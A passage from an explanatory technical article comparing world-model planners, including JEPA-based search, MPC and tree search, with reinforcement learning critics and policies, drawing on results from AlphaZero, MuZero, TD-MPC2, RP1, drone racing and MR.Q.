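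CEM works well even when random candidates rarely solve the whole task, if the cost function rewards partial success. Suppose a task requires five particular actions in a row, and a random candidate has a one in ten chance of getting each one right. Only about one candidate in 100,000 gets all five right, while a typical search tests 9,000. If candidates with the first two actions right already score better than the rest, CEM can settle on those actions and then look for the third. A wall between the agent and its goal can remove this guidance, because the first steps toward the door make the score worse.

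Extra computation helps little in such cases. In tests by You and colleagues, giving the planner with plain latent distance four times as many candidates raised its success on the farthest goals by at most 3.2 points on any task. Liu and colleagues gave the lowest level of the H-JEPA planner five times as many candidates, and its success went from 72% to 70%. Three runs of this planner solved 68%, 80% and 68% of the same 50 tasks, but 92% of the tasks were solved in at least one run, so the model was good enough for most of them, and whether the search found a working plan was partly luck.

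A planner can avoid exponential growth when many action sequences lead to the same state. The corridor has only five cells, so a planner can store the best route to each cell and discard the other routes. A robot with continuous movements almost never returns to exactly the same latent state, so its planner can't merge plans this way unless it treats similar states as equal.

Prediction errors can also grow larger over a longer horizon. In the two-room environment, Singh's model could predict at least 75 moves ahead with little error, but the planner looked only 25 moves ahead, so it could have searched further. In tasks where the robot handles objects, the predictions may become too inaccurate before the horizon is long enough to show the benefit of a detour.

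### Plans that never look

All the planners that have appeared here so far compare fixed sequences of actions. This causes a problem when something important is hidden.

Suppose an agent faces two closed doors. Behind one is a prize worth 10 and behind the other is a loss of 10, with each arrangement equally likely. The agent can open a door immediately or, at a loss of 1, first look through a window that shows where the prize is.

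| Plan | Prize behind A | Prize behind B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open A | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| Open B | −10 | 10 | 0 |
| Look, then open A | 9 | −11 | −1 |
| Look, then open B | −11 | 9 | −1 |
| Look, then open the door with the prize | 9 | 9 | 9 |

In the best plan, the second action depends on what the agent sees. A planner that compares only fixed sequences considers just the first four plans. In those plans, looking lowers the reward by 1 without changing which door the agent opens, so the planner opens a door immediately and earns 0 on average.

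Replanning would help after the agent looks, because the next plan would start from the new information. But the agent has to decide whether to look before it has that information, and at that point looking scores −1 and opening a door scores 0, so it never looks. A longer horizon or a more accurate model of the doors doesn't change this as long as the planner fixes every action in advance.

The planner has to consider plans that branch:

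1. Keep a probability for each hidden possibility, here one half for each door.
2. For each action, predict every observation that could follow and how likely it is.
3. Update the probabilities for each observation, and find the best next action in that case.
4. Average the results, using the likelihood of each observation as its weight.

This gives looking a value of −1 + ½ · 10 + ½ · 10 = 9, so the agent looks. If the view indicates the right door with probability p, following it earns 10p − 10(1 − p) on average. Subtracting 1 for looking leaves 20p − 11, so the view has to be right more than 55% of the time for the total to be positive.

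Branching makes the search larger, because the tree now splits at every observation as well as every action. It also requires a model that can predict several outcomes. The JEPA predictors that researchers have used for robot control return a single latent state. If two outcomes are equally likely, the prediction with the lowest average squared error is halfway between them and may match neither. LeCun's 2022 design gives the predictor an extra input, which the planner can vary to predict different outcomes.

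A designer could instead subtract a bonus from the cost whenever an action is likely to reduce uncertainty. This takes less compute, but the designer has to decide how much information is worth, and an agent with too large a bonus would keep looking when it should act. Reinforcement learning can also train a policy with a memory to look first. During practice, the policy sometimes looks and then opens the right door, and the reward of 9 makes it more likely to repeat both steps. The policy learns how to respond to what it sees, so nobody has to build the branches into a search.

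### Time limits on acting

A plan is useful only if it's ready in time. In tests by You et al., one CEM search with LeWorldModel took about half a second. A car at 100 kilometers per hour travels about 14 meters in that time, so the planner's starting state would be out of date by the end of the search.

Many robots need new commands much more often. At 50 commands per second, a planner that replans for every command has 20 milliseconds per search, about a twenty-fifth of the time LeWorldModel's planner took. If search time is proportional to the number of predictions, that is enough for one round of 300 candidates instead of 30 rounds.

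A robot can save time by carrying out several actions before it plans again. In Singh's tests, LeWorldModel's planner made 25 moves between searches. That works in a room where little moves, but the agent can't correct a wrong prediction or respond to a moving obstacle until it finishes all 25. A planner can also start from the unused part of its last plan, or predict where the robot will be when the search ends and plan from there. Both methods reduce delay but rely more heavily on earlier predictions.

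Learned proposals save the most computation. Liu and colleagues' method used only 8 to 16 proposals per level and no gradient steps. It solved 68.7% of the maze tasks, about as many as the original planner, with roughly 360 times less computation. Some reactions, such as tightening the grip on a slipping cup, have to be faster still. For those, LeCun's design uses the fast policy alone, so the agent must have learned the reaction beforehand.

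## What can reinforcement learning repair in a planner, and when should it be used?

Reinforcement learning (RL) can address four weaknesses in a planner. If the planning horizon is short, RL can train a critic to estimate the value of what happens beyond it. If the world model makes wrong predictions, RL can steer the agent toward experience that exposes them. RL can also supply promising action sequences, so that the search doesn't start from random ones and miss good plans, and it can train a fast policy when planning is too slow. Imitation and ordinary supervised learning can provide some of the same benefits, however, so each case needs checking before an improvement is attributed to RL.

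### How much a critic helps

Suppose a planner has a perfect world model and always finds the plan with the highest estimated reward. It looks h steps ahead and relies on a critic for everything after that. If the critic's estimate is never off by more than e, then the reward the planner loses, compared with the best possible behavior, is limited to

loss ≤ 2 · γ^h · e / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount. The argument is short. The planner multiplies the critic's estimate by γ^h, so it misjudges any plan by at most γ^h · e. It may underrate the best plan by that amount and overrate a worse one by the same amount, so a wrong choice costs at most 2 · γ^h · e. If the planner makes such a choice at every step, the discounted losses add up to 1/(1 − γ) times as much.

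With γ = 0.9 and e = 1, the limit is:

| Steps of lookahead | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest possible loss | 18 | 11.8 | 7.0 | 2.4 | 0.1 |

Satinder Singh and Richard Yee published the one-step version in 1994. In the formula, a more accurate critic can substitute for a deeper search, and vice versa. Halving the critic's error has the same effect on the limit as searching about seven steps further ahead.

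A learned model changes this, because each extra step also adds prediction error. Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2020), in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning*, worked out the trade-off. Let m be the largest share of probability that the model puts on wrong next states, R the largest reward for one step, and V the largest value the critic can return. The planner then misjudges a plan by at most

m · [ R · (γ + 2γ² + … + (h − 1) · γ^(h−1)) + h · γ^h · V ] + γ^h · e

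After t steps the model has reached a wrong state with a probability of at most t · m, which is why the weights in the first sum rise from 1 to h − 1. The last term is the critic's share, and it shrinks with h as before. For γ = 0.9, e = 1, m = 0.001, R = 10 and V = 50, the numbers are:

| Steps of lookahead | Error from the model | Error from the critic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
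| 5 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.76 |
| 20 | 0.67 | 0.12 | 0.79 |
| 50 | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.89 |

The best horizon here is about 11 steps, but this depends heavily on the model's accuracy. With ten times the model error, one step would be best, and with a perfect model, a longer horizon would always be better. The formula also assumes that model errors add up. When they multiply instead, as in pole balancing, the best horizon is shorter.

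For an agent that replans at every step, the total loss is at most 2/(1 − γ) times the last column, or about 15 at the best horizon. Sikchi and colleagues' published bound is lower because it divides by 1 − γ^h instead of 1 − γ. That amounts to counting one mistake every h steps, as if the agent completed each plan before making the next. Their bound also includes a term for a search that misses the best plan.

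In one of their experiments, a simulated radio-controlled car had to drive fast around a small circle, which requires drifting. A planner with no critic never learned to drift, because the benefit of drifting came after the end of its planning horizon. The same kind of planner did learn to drift when it had a critic.

### Lookahead as a Newton step

The worst-case limit falls in proportion to the critic's error. Bertsekas (2024), in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, argues that lookahead usually does much better than this limit because it amounts to a step of Newton's method. Newton's method solves an equation by replacing its curve with the tangent at the current guess and finding the tangent's solution instead. Close to the true solution, each step roughly squares the error, which makes a small error much smaller.

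A robot on a line makes a simple example. Its position is x, a push u moves it to x + u, and each step costs x² + u². The lowest possible total cost from position x turns out to be 1.618x². Suppose the critic has the right form, K · x², but the wrong K. The planner looks one step ahead and chooses the push that minimizes the immediate cost plus the critic's estimate:

| Critic's K | Chosen push | True total cost of acting this way |
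|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | unlimited |
| 1 | −0.5x | 1.667x² |
| 1.5 | −0.6x | 1.619x² |
| 1.618 | −0.618x | 1.618x² |

A critic whose estimate is 38% too low produces behavior with a cost only 3% higher than necessary. Reducing the critic's error about fivefold, from 0.618 to 0.118, reduces the excess cost almost fiftyfold.

The first row shows how the method can fail. If the critic assigns no cost to the future, any push seems to add cost without any benefit, so the robot stays where it is and incurs a cost of x² at every step. A longer horizon solves this problem. Looking two steps ahead with K = 0 gives the same push as looking one step ahead with K = 1, and looking three steps ahead with K = 0 gives the same push as looking one step ahead with K = 1.5. Each extra step of lookahead starts the Newton step closer to the solution.

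Bertsekas concludes from this that only the first step of the plan has to be exact, since the later steps just improve the starting point. A designer can save computation by replacing random events after the first step with their average, and use the savings to plan over a longer horizon. Discarding candidate first moves too early is riskier, and he criticizes Monte Carlo tree search for often doing so.

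Bertsekas concludes that the quality of the result depends mostly on the search at the moment of action, and less on training beforehand. This favors LeCun's emphasis on planning, but it assumes that the model is accurate and doesn't change, and that the critic is good enough for the Newton step to work. When the critic is too far off, Bertsekas recommends a more powerful network or a longer horizon, so in his scheme a designer can repair bad plans with more learning or more search.

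### AlphaZero, MuZero and TD-MPC2

Search can also produce the training data for the critic that guides it. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself, repeats this loop:

1. For each position, run a tree search. A neural network rates the positions that the search reaches and suggests which moves to try.
2. Play one of the moves that the search visited most.
3. After the game, train the network's ratings to predict who won, and train its suggestions to match how often the search visited each move.
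4. Start the next game with the improved network.

The network learns its ratings through reinforcement learning, with the result of the game as the reward. It learns to suggest moves by imitating the search. The search usually finds better moves than the network suggests, so imitating it improves the network, and the better network makes the next search more effective. MuZero uses the same loop without being given the rules, training its world model along with the ratings and suggestions.

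Bertsekas points out that AlphaZero combines its network's suggestions with search because the suggestions alone are too inaccurate, and that the search greatly improves its play. But in a footnote he mentions a later chess program that reached grandmaster level by looking just one move ahead with a network of 270 million parameters. A good enough critic can apparently replace most of the search, at least in a game with fixed rules and plenty of training data.

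Looking ahead matters even more inside such a loop, because one round's errors affect what the next round learns. If a critic error of 1 enters in every round, the standard limit on the long-run loss, which *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) restates, is 2γ · e / (1 − γ)². With γ = 0.9 this comes to 180, ten times the limit for a single use of the critic. *How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) proves a limit for two loops that search h steps ahead. With exact search it is

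2 · γ^h · e / [ (1 − γ) · (1 − γ^h) ]

which is also 180 for one step but only 10.7 for ten.

TD-MPC2 applies the idea to continuous movements. It learns an encoder, a latent dynamics model, a reward model, a group of critics and a policy, all from the agent's own experience. To choose an action, it samples sequences with MPPI, including some that the policy proposes. It scores each sequence of H steps by

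r(0) + γ · r(1) + … + γ^(H−1) · r(H−1) + γ^H · Q

where the r terms are predicted rewards and Q is the critics' estimate for the final state. The critics learn with much the same update as the Q-learner in the corridor, and the policy learns to choose actions that the critics rate highly, so both parts use reinforcement learning.

This design has a problem when the planner and the policy behave differently. The planner chooses the actions that fill the agent's memory, but the critics estimate what would happen if the policy took over, so they must evaluate actions that rarely appear in the data. Sikchi and colleagues found the same problem in their system and reduced it by keeping the search close to the policy. *TD-M(PC)²* instead keeps the policy close to the planner's recorded actions.

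*Beyond Policy Alignment* (Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias, 2026) changes three other parts of the loop. The critics learn from several rewards at a time, so a fall affects their estimates for earlier states sooner. During planning, a plan's score is reduced when the critics disagree about its final state. The policy imitates the planner's actions, with more weight on actions from successful episodes. On a hard balancing task for a simulated humanoid, these changes raised the average score from 98 to 387, but the result varied enormously between training runs. They lowered the average score on five of thirteen humanoid tasks. On a hurdle task, removing the change to the critics' training raised the score from 466 to 530, so combining all three repairs isn't always best.

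### Adding a critic to a JEPA

The planners in TD-MPC2 and AlphaZero use critics that were trained alongside them. A JEPA planner usually has no critic and judges its progress by the distance to the goal in latent space, which can be badly misleading when a wall stands between the agent and its goal. LeCun and his co-workers have tried to fix this with reinforcement learning.

In *Value-Guided Action Planning with JEPA World Models*, Destrade, Bounou and colleagues (2026) train the encoder so that the distance between two latent states approximates the number of steps needed to get from one to the other. They use implicit Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that learns entirely from recordings. Its loss function penalizes overestimates of the number of steps much more than underestimates, which pushes the estimate toward the shortest trips in the data rather than the average trip.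 In their best version, the distance from A to B can differ from the distance from B to A.

They tested the encoders in a room with a wall and a door, and in mazes absent from the training data:

| How the encoder learned | Wall, small steps | Wall, large steps | New mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 55% | 89% | 54% |
| Implicit Q-learning | 71% | 96% | 63% |
| Both together | 61% | 85% | 43% |

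The maze figures come from 80 trials each, so the nine-point gain could be due to chance. The wall results are more reliable. In the last row, adding the prediction loss to the encoder's training made every result worse, which is a problem for a design that uses one representation for both prediction and planning. Destrade and colleagues expect encoders trained by prediction to be more general and to cope better with random events.

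A separate critic avoids this conflict because it leaves the world model unchanged. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* introduces RP1, which trains such a critic on recorded trips and then learns how to search. RP1 starts with a plan in which every action is zero. The world model predicts where the plan leads, the critic estimates how many steps would remain, and the system calculates how changing each action would affect that estimate. A small network uses this information to revise the plan. After eight revisions, RP1 has used nine rollouts, compared with 9,000 for the cross-entropy method (CEM), the strongest competing method.

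RP1 was tested with two world models. The results with LeWorldModel make it possible to separate the benefit of the critic from the benefit of the learned search:

| Task | CEM with latent distance | CEM with the critic | RP1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rooms, goal 25 steps away | 84.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Two rooms, goal 100 steps away | 13.3% | 73.0% | 99.3% |
| Robot arm reaches a position | 98.7% | 88.0% | 100.0% |
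| Move a cube, goal 25 steps away | 74.0% | 80.0% | 92.7% |
| Move a cube, goal 100 steps away | 58.0% | 77.7% | 85.3% |

Most of the gain in the two rooms comes from the critic. On the reaching task, where latent distance already works well, the critic made CEM worse. The cube scores are inflated, because an agent that does nothing passes 56% of the nearer tasks and 45% of the farther ones.

RP1 reduces planning time by less than it reduces rollouts, because a graphics processor can evaluate many of CEM's candidates at once. RP1 is 13 times faster than CEM for one planner and 67 times faster when 50 planners share a processor. It must be trained separately for each world model and planning distance. RP1 is not updated on new experience during training, but selecting the best version took 43,200 simulated episodes for each combination of task, distance and world model.

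Some of RP1's remaining failures came from errors in the world model. When the gripper missed the cube, LeWorldModel sometimes predicted that the cube would stick to the arm anyway. Better search can't repair such errors, and a planner trained inside the model learns to rely on them. The remedy was to run the planner in the simulator, add the new recordings to the training data, fine-tune the world model, and train the planner again. Success on the nearer cube tasks rose from 92.7% to 95.0% with LeWorldModel and from 85.3% to 93.3% with PLDM. Here the trained planner helped find the model's mistakes, but supervised learning corrected them.

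### Better searches without reinforcement learning

Other recent systems get similar improvements without rewards. *IMWM* (Gao, Han and colleagues, 2026) adds an "intuition model", which learns from demonstrations to recognize actions that fit a given start and goal. Before each search, the agent looks up a demonstration with a similar start and goal, and CEM samples its first candidates around the recorded actions. The intuition model then helps score the candidates. With the same number of rollouts, the success rate rose from 87.7% to 99.2% on the two-room task and from 66.2% to 94.7% on the cube task.

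In *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models*, Pham and Bera (2026) train a network to copy expert action sequences, then use gradient search to improve the plan it produces. Average success rose from 77.5% to 94.8%, but not from imitation alone, because they also added a penalty for differences between the predicted physical state and the goal. Despite its name, CriticJEPA also gets its proposals from imitation.

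In *LePlanner*, Bansal, Naphade and colleagues (2026) train a network that, like RP1, repeatedly revises a plan with the help of a frozen world model. The network learns by reducing the latent distance to the goal, without rewards or training to copy recorded actions. The recorded actions are used only to penalize plans whose actions would be very unusual in the data. The method is designed partly to solve a problem the paper calls procrastination. If a planner has to reach its goal by the end of a five-step plan but replans after every step, it always has five more steps. It can put off arriving indefinitely, even though each plan correctly predicts that it could arrive in time. On a block-pushing task, CEM succeeded in only 34% of trials when it replanned after each block of actions, compared with 90% when it carried out five blocks of actions before replanning. LePlanner is instead trained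 to arrive as early as the recorded trip did and then stay at the goal.

Sorting the added parts by how they learn gives a fairly clear pattern:

| System | Added part | How the part learns |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, MuZero | Position ratings | RL |
| AlphaZero, MuZero | Move suggestions | Imitation of the search |
| TD-MPC2 | Critics and policy | RL |
| Boyalakuntla and colleagues' system | Critics | RL |
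| Boyalakuntla and colleagues' system | Policy | RL and imitation of the planner |
| Destrade and colleagues' system | Encoder that measures cost | RL from recordings |
| RP1 | Critic | RL from recordings |
| RP1 | Plan-revising network | Training in imagination against the critic |
| LePlanner | Plan-revising network | Gradients through the model, with no reward |
| IMWM | Intuition model | Demonstrations |
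| Pham and Bera's system | First plan | Imitation of experts |

All the parts that estimate long-term cost or reward use RL. The parts that propose or revise actions learn in several ways, and imitation often works when there is a good planner or expert to copy.

### Does a failed prediction call for reinforcement learning?

LeCun would use RL to adjust the world model or the critic only "when planning doesn't yield the predicted outcome". A prediction can be right or wrong, and the task can succeed or fail, so there are four cases to consider:

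| | Task succeeds | Task fails |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction right | The rule doesn't apply, and nothing needs repair | The rule doesn't apply, but the cost, critic or search needs repair |
| Prediction wrong | The rule applies, though the error may be harmless | The rule applies, and the model needs repair |

The top right case is the main problem for the rule, and it is common. Gao and colleagues replaced the learned predictor with the simulator itself, which made every prediction correct. The planner still failed in 14.5% of trials in the two rooms and 23.2% on the cube task. In 86 of the 87 failures in the two rooms and 127 of the 139 on the cube task, neither of the trial's two searches included a candidate that reached the goal.

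Gao and colleagues blame the search for these failures. The cost function probably contributed, because CEM uses it to choose where to sample next. In the tests of RP1, CEM solved every nearby problem in the two rooms with the same number of candidates once it had a learned critic. Whether the search or the cost function was at fault, more accurate predictions would not have helped. Nor would they help a procrastinating planner, whose objective is at fault even if its model is perfect.

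When both the prediction and the task fail, as when the gripper misses the cube, the rule does trigger learning. But correcting the model is ordinary supervised learning, and a reward would add little because it only scores the outcome and doesn't show what the model should have predicted. RL could help the agent choose where to look for further mistakes, for example by rewarding it for reaching states where several models' predictions differ.

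If the prediction is wrong but the task succeeds, the error may not matter. A cup that lands a centimeter left of the predicted spot is still on the table. In an environment with random events, some predictions will always be wrong, so a planner that learned from every error would never stop learning. The rule needs a threshold, or a test of whether the error would change the choice of action.

A planner can benefit from learning even when its plans work. AlphaZero is given the rules of chess, so it always predicts correctly which position a move will produce, but it still learns from every game it wins. A robot that needs 16 seconds of search for each movement could act much sooner if it trained a policy on its successful plans. LeCun's 2022 design includes this kind of imitation, and its critic learns from stored states even when no plan has failed. The rule on his slides therefore leaves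 out some of the learning in the design it summarizes.

The rule would be more useful if "predicted outcome" included the critic's estimate of the remaining cost, which can be wrong even when the world model is right. For example, a robot may be in front of a wall with its goal just behind the wall. Each move costs 1, and the critic estimates that one move remains. The robot makes a move but stays at the wall, and the critic gives the same estimate. The first estimate should have been 2, because the robot has made one move and still has one to make. If the critic corrects itself after every such move, the estimated cost at the wall keeps rising until a route through a door looks better. This correction is reinforcement learning, and it repairs a failure that comparing predicted and observed states would miss.

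Even this version misses some failures of search. A critic that estimates the cost under the best possible behavior may be right that the goal is 20 moves away, even when the planner finds only plans that bring the agent no closer. The remedy is then a better search or better proposals. An agent could detect the problem by occasionally running a much longer search and checking whether it finds a better plan.

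### What only reinforcement learning provides

Supervised learning can train some critics, such as Singh's network for the two-room environment. But such a network learns how long the recorded trips took, and those trips can be much longer than necessary.

Suppose one recorded trip goes from A to C in 4 steps, then wanders for 16 more before reaching B. Another goes from C to B in 3 steps. A supervised critic learns that A is 20 steps from B, because the only trip from A took that long. RL learns that C can be 3 steps from B and adds the 4 steps from A to C to get 7, even though no recorded trip follows the whole route. A planner with a long enough horizon could find the same route by chaining its predictions, but with a critic it can stop predicting at C and use the critic's estimate for the rest.

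Sikchi and colleagues tested this difference. In one version of their system, the critic estimated the results of the behavior stored in memory, and in another it estimated the results of the best behavior it could infer. The first version performed poorly. RL is therefore clearly useful when the horizon is short and the available experience is far from the best possible behavior. If experts have already recorded good trips, the difference shrinks, and imitation may be enough.

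### Letting the more certain controller decide

LeCun's rule covers when an agent should learn, but an agent with both a planner and a trained policy must also decide which of them should act. In 2005 the neuroscientists Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed that animal brains choose between two such systems, one that searches through a model of the environment and one that stores values learned by trial and error. In their theory, each system tracks how uncertain its estimates are, and the less uncertain one takes control.

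The planning system is more reliable at first because it makes better use of limited experience. But its search uses shortcuts and approximations, which leave some uncertainty however much the animal practices. The stored values start out much less reliable but keep improving. Suppose that after n trials the variance of the planner's estimate is 1/n + 0.1 and the variance of the stored value is 10/n. After 10 trials these are 0.2 and 1, so the planner controls behavior. They are equal after 90 trials. After that the stored value has the lower variance, so habit controls behavior.

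The theory explains a well-known result with rats. After moderate training, a rat that presses a lever for food will press less if experimenters make the food unpleasant. After much longer training, it tends to keep pressing, because its behavior is then controlled by habit rather than by the planner, which would adjust immediately to the food's lost value.

This arrangement gives trial-and-error learning a larger role than LeCun does. Both systems learn all the time, and the habit can take over even when no plan has failed. The rats also show that a stored value based on a lot of experience can have low uncertainty and still be wrong because the goal has changed. An artificial agent could reduce this risk by handing control back to the planner whenever someone edits the objective.

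It would also need a trustworthy measure of uncertainty, which is hard to get from neural networks. Boyalakuntla and colleagues measure the disagreement among several critics but warn that this isn't a calibrated estimate of their error, and critics trained on the same data can make the same mistake. Gao and colleagues use a simpler check, comparing the intuition model's scores for the recorded actions it has retrieved with its scores for random actions before the search begins. If the retrieved actions don't score clearly better, the agent plans without the intuition model. On the task where an arm reaches for a target, the check switched the intuition model off, and the success rate stayed within a percentage point of the ordinary planner's.

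## Which performs better when both have ample data or simulation?

Simulators make it easy to give a reinforcement learning policy a lot of practice, and in drone racing a policy trained this way beat the planners. The result parallels the theory of Daw, Niv and Dayan, in which habits take over from planning once an animal has practiced enough.

### Drone racing

A racing drone has to fly through a series of gates in a fixed order as fast as it can. *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song, Romero and colleagues, 2023) compared a policy trained by reinforcement learning (RL) with two controllers based on model-predictive control (MPC). All three relied on the same simple physics model of the drone. The MPC controllers used it to plan during the flight, while the policy trained in it beforehand.

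Neither MPC controller minimized lap time directly, because that calculation takes hours. One of them, trajectory tracking, followed the fastest possible flight, which a computer had worked out in advance. The other, contouring control, received only a path and chose its own speed along it. The RL policy had no path at all. Its reward at step k was

r(k) = ‖g − p(k−1)‖ − ‖g − p(k)‖ − 0.01 · ‖ω(k)‖

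where g is the center of the next gate, p is the drone's position and ω is its rate of rotation. A drone that closes the distance to the gate from 10 meters to 9.6 while rotating at 5 radians per second earns 0.4 − 0.05 = 0.35. A crash costs 10 points, and finishing the race earns 10.

Each controller flew from 50 starting positions in two simulators, one with the simple physics and one with realistic aerodynamics, and then flew a real drone:

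| | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | RL policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple simulator | 4.92 s, 44% succeed | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| Realistic simulator | 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Real drone | 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

Trajectory tracking had the fastest laps when the physics was close to its assumptions, but it crashed in more than half of its flights. The fastest flight uses full power all the time, which leaves the drone none to correct an error. Earlier researchers had flown both MPC controllers successfully on real drones, but only by limiting the thrust or tuning the controller by hand. Their laps took 6.12 and 5.8 seconds.

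Song and colleagues tested whether RL had won because it was the better optimizer or because it had a better objective. A better optimizer should also have followed the precomputed flight more accurately, but when they trained a policy to minimize the same tracking cost as MPC, it followed the flight less accurately than MPC did. They then used one RL algorithm to train two policies, one on the tracking cost and one on progress toward the gates. In the realistic simulator, the policy trained on gate progress passed every gate and the one trained on tracking failed. They concluded that RL had won because it optimized a better objective. A tracking cost penalizes any departure from the plan, even a safe one, whereas the critic trained on gate progress gave low values to positions near the edge of a gate, where a crash is likely.

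This is evidence against planners that follow a precomputed path, whereas LeCun's planner would optimize the task objective directly. The solvers in the study couldn't use the gate reward because it isn't convex, but sampling methods such as CEM and MPPI don't require convexity. A planner with a short horizon might still rush to one gate and arrive at a bad angle for the next, so it would probably need a critic. Song and colleagues didn't test such a planner.

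The RL policy also depended on a model, since it trained entirely in a simulator based on equations of motion. This amounts to training in imagination with a hand-written world model. After ten minutes of training on an ordinary workstation, a policy flying a more powerful drone outraced three professional pilots, including a former world champion. But it had help from motion-capture cameras that measured its position almost perfectly, and it reacted with less delay than the pilots.

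### A planner inside the policy

Three of the same researchers later helped to combine the two methods. Romero, Aljalbout and colleagues (2023), in *Actor-Critic Model Predictive Control*, built a policy that ends in a small planner:

1. A neural network reads the drone's velocity and orientation and the positions of the next two gates. From these it computes a cost function for the next few moments.
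2. An MPC solver uses the drone's equations of motion to find the commands with the lowest cost.
3. The drone carries out the first command, and the process starts again.

The cost has the form

J = Σ ( yᵀ · Q · y + p · y )

where y lists the drone's state and command at each planned step, and the network supplies the weights Q and p. During training, the agent receives almost the same gate reward as before, and RL adjusts the network by passing gradients back through the solver. Nobody has to draw a path or write a cost function, because RL learns which short-term costs lead to fast laps.

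Romero and colleagues compared this hybrid in simulation with an ordinary RL policy and a trajectory-tracking MPC. In one test, they spread the starting positions over a cube three times as wide as the one used in training. In another, they added a gust that pushed the drone with a force of 1.5 times its weight, though neither learned controller had trained with wind.

| Successful flights | RL policy | Tracking MPC | Hybrid |
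|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal track, wider starts | 75% | 65% | 90% |
| Vertical track, wider starts | 54% | 72% | 64% |
| Vertical track, strong gust | 6.5% | 0% | 83% |

The gust put the drone into states the ordinary policy had never practiced, but the hybrid could still use the laws of motion to work out a sensible command. MPC succeeded most often on the vertical track without wind, but it flew at less than half the speed of the other controllers because it mostly let the drone fall.

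On a real drone, the hybrid and the ordinary policy were about equally fast, with laps of 5.40 and 5.39 seconds. The hybrid's robustness requires more computation. The hybrid needs 13.5 milliseconds per command, compared with 0.5 for the policy, and took 11.5 hours to train, compared with 21 minutes. The version that raced planned only two steps ahead. Planning five steps ahead would have taken 37.5 milliseconds, too long for a drone that needs a new command every 20 milliseconds.

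The planner's horizon is so short that it depends on RL for anything further ahead. In a simple hovering task, Romero and colleagues could accurately predict the learned cost from the slope and curvature of the critic, so the cost function apparently gave the planner much of the critic's estimate of long-term reward. This is close to the short, critic-guided search that Bertsekas recommends, but it needs known equations of motion, which a robot that folds laundry doesn't have.

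### MuZero with and without search

MuZero has a policy, a critic and a tree search, so researchers can remove the search at different points and see what it contributes. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, did this on eight tasks, which included Go on a small board, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, video games and simulated robots. They set the score of an untrained agent at 0 and that of the full MuZero at 100:

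| What the agent uses tree search for | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nothing (it looks one step ahead to compute training targets) | 46.7 |
| Choosing actions during training | 66.7 |
| Computing training targets | 68.5 |
| Both of these | 90.3 |
| Both of these, and choosing actions after training | 100 |

Search during training almost doubled the median score, while search after training added less than ten points. By then the policy had learned most of what the search could find. Search after training still mattered a lot in two tasks, Go and swinging up a jointed pendulum (Acrobot).

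Deep search was rarely necessary. Agents that looked only two steps ahead during training did reasonably well even in Go and Sokoban. Searching more after training could hurt. With 625 simulated steps per move, several times the normal number, the median score was 4.7 points below ordinary MuZero's. Replacing the learned model with the real simulator improved the median by only about 2 points, so model errors weren't the main limit.

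The development of computer chess fits these results. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), which introduced MuZero, described model-free methods as far behind in games that require precise lookahead. The chess program in Bertsekas's footnote has since reached grandmaster level while looking only one move ahead. But it learned from positions that Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, had evaluated by searching, so the search was done to produce the training data instead of during play.

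### Prediction without planning

If most of the benefit of a world model comes during training, an agent might get it without planning. *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Fujimoto, D'Oro et al., 2025) tested this with MR.Q, an agent that neither searches nor trains on imagined experience. Its encoder turns a state and an action into a list of numbers, from which a linear model has to predict the reward, the next latent state and whether the episode is over. A critic and a policy then learn from these representations by ordinary model-free RL.

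The idea comes from a result about linear systems. Suppose the weights w_r predict the reward from z, and the matrix W predicts the next z. An agent that rolls this model forward forever and adds up the discounted rewards arrives at a critic with the weights

w = w_r + γ · W · w_r + γ² · W² · w_r + …

Fujimoto and colleagues prove that, in the linear case, a model-free update converges to the same weights as a model-based one using the same representation, so imagined rollouts add nothing to the final critic. The proof inspired MR.Q's design but doesn't guarantee that it works, because MR.Q did much worse with a linear critic.

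"Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning" tested MR.Q, a model-free method, with the same settings on 118 tasks: 5 walking and running tasks from OpenAI Gym, 28 robot tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, the same 28 with camera images as input, and 57 Atari games. The main comparisons were with TD-MPC2, which plans with a learned model and critics, and DreamerV3, which trains a policy on experience simulated by a learned model. MR.Q had the best average on both versions of the Control Suite. In Gym, it came slightly behind TD7, a specialized model-free method. DreamerV3 did best in Atari with a network 40 times larger, but it never learned the Control Suite's dog and humanoid tasks.

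When Fujimoto and colleagues removed the prediction objective from MR.Q, its average score fell in all four groups. In Atari it fell by 78 points on a scale where a human player scores 100. This supports LeCun's view that prediction provides a rich training signal, but not his view that the agent should then plan with those predictions. Fujimoto and colleagues say that planning and simulated experience "may be simply unnecessary" in these benchmarks and that harder problems might be needed to show their value.

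The benchmarks also suit a policy, because the agent trains separately on each task and never faces a new goal. MR.Q isn't designed for tasks where rewards are hard to find or where the agent has to remember what it saw earlier.

### Practice in an imagined Minecraft

Finding a diamond in Minecraft is a much longer task, taking an experienced player about 20 minutes, and a reward that comes only at the end gives an agent little guidance. According to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), DreamerV3 was the first agent to find diamonds without human data or a designed sequence of lessons. All the DreamerV3 agents tested succeeded within 100 million steps in the real game.

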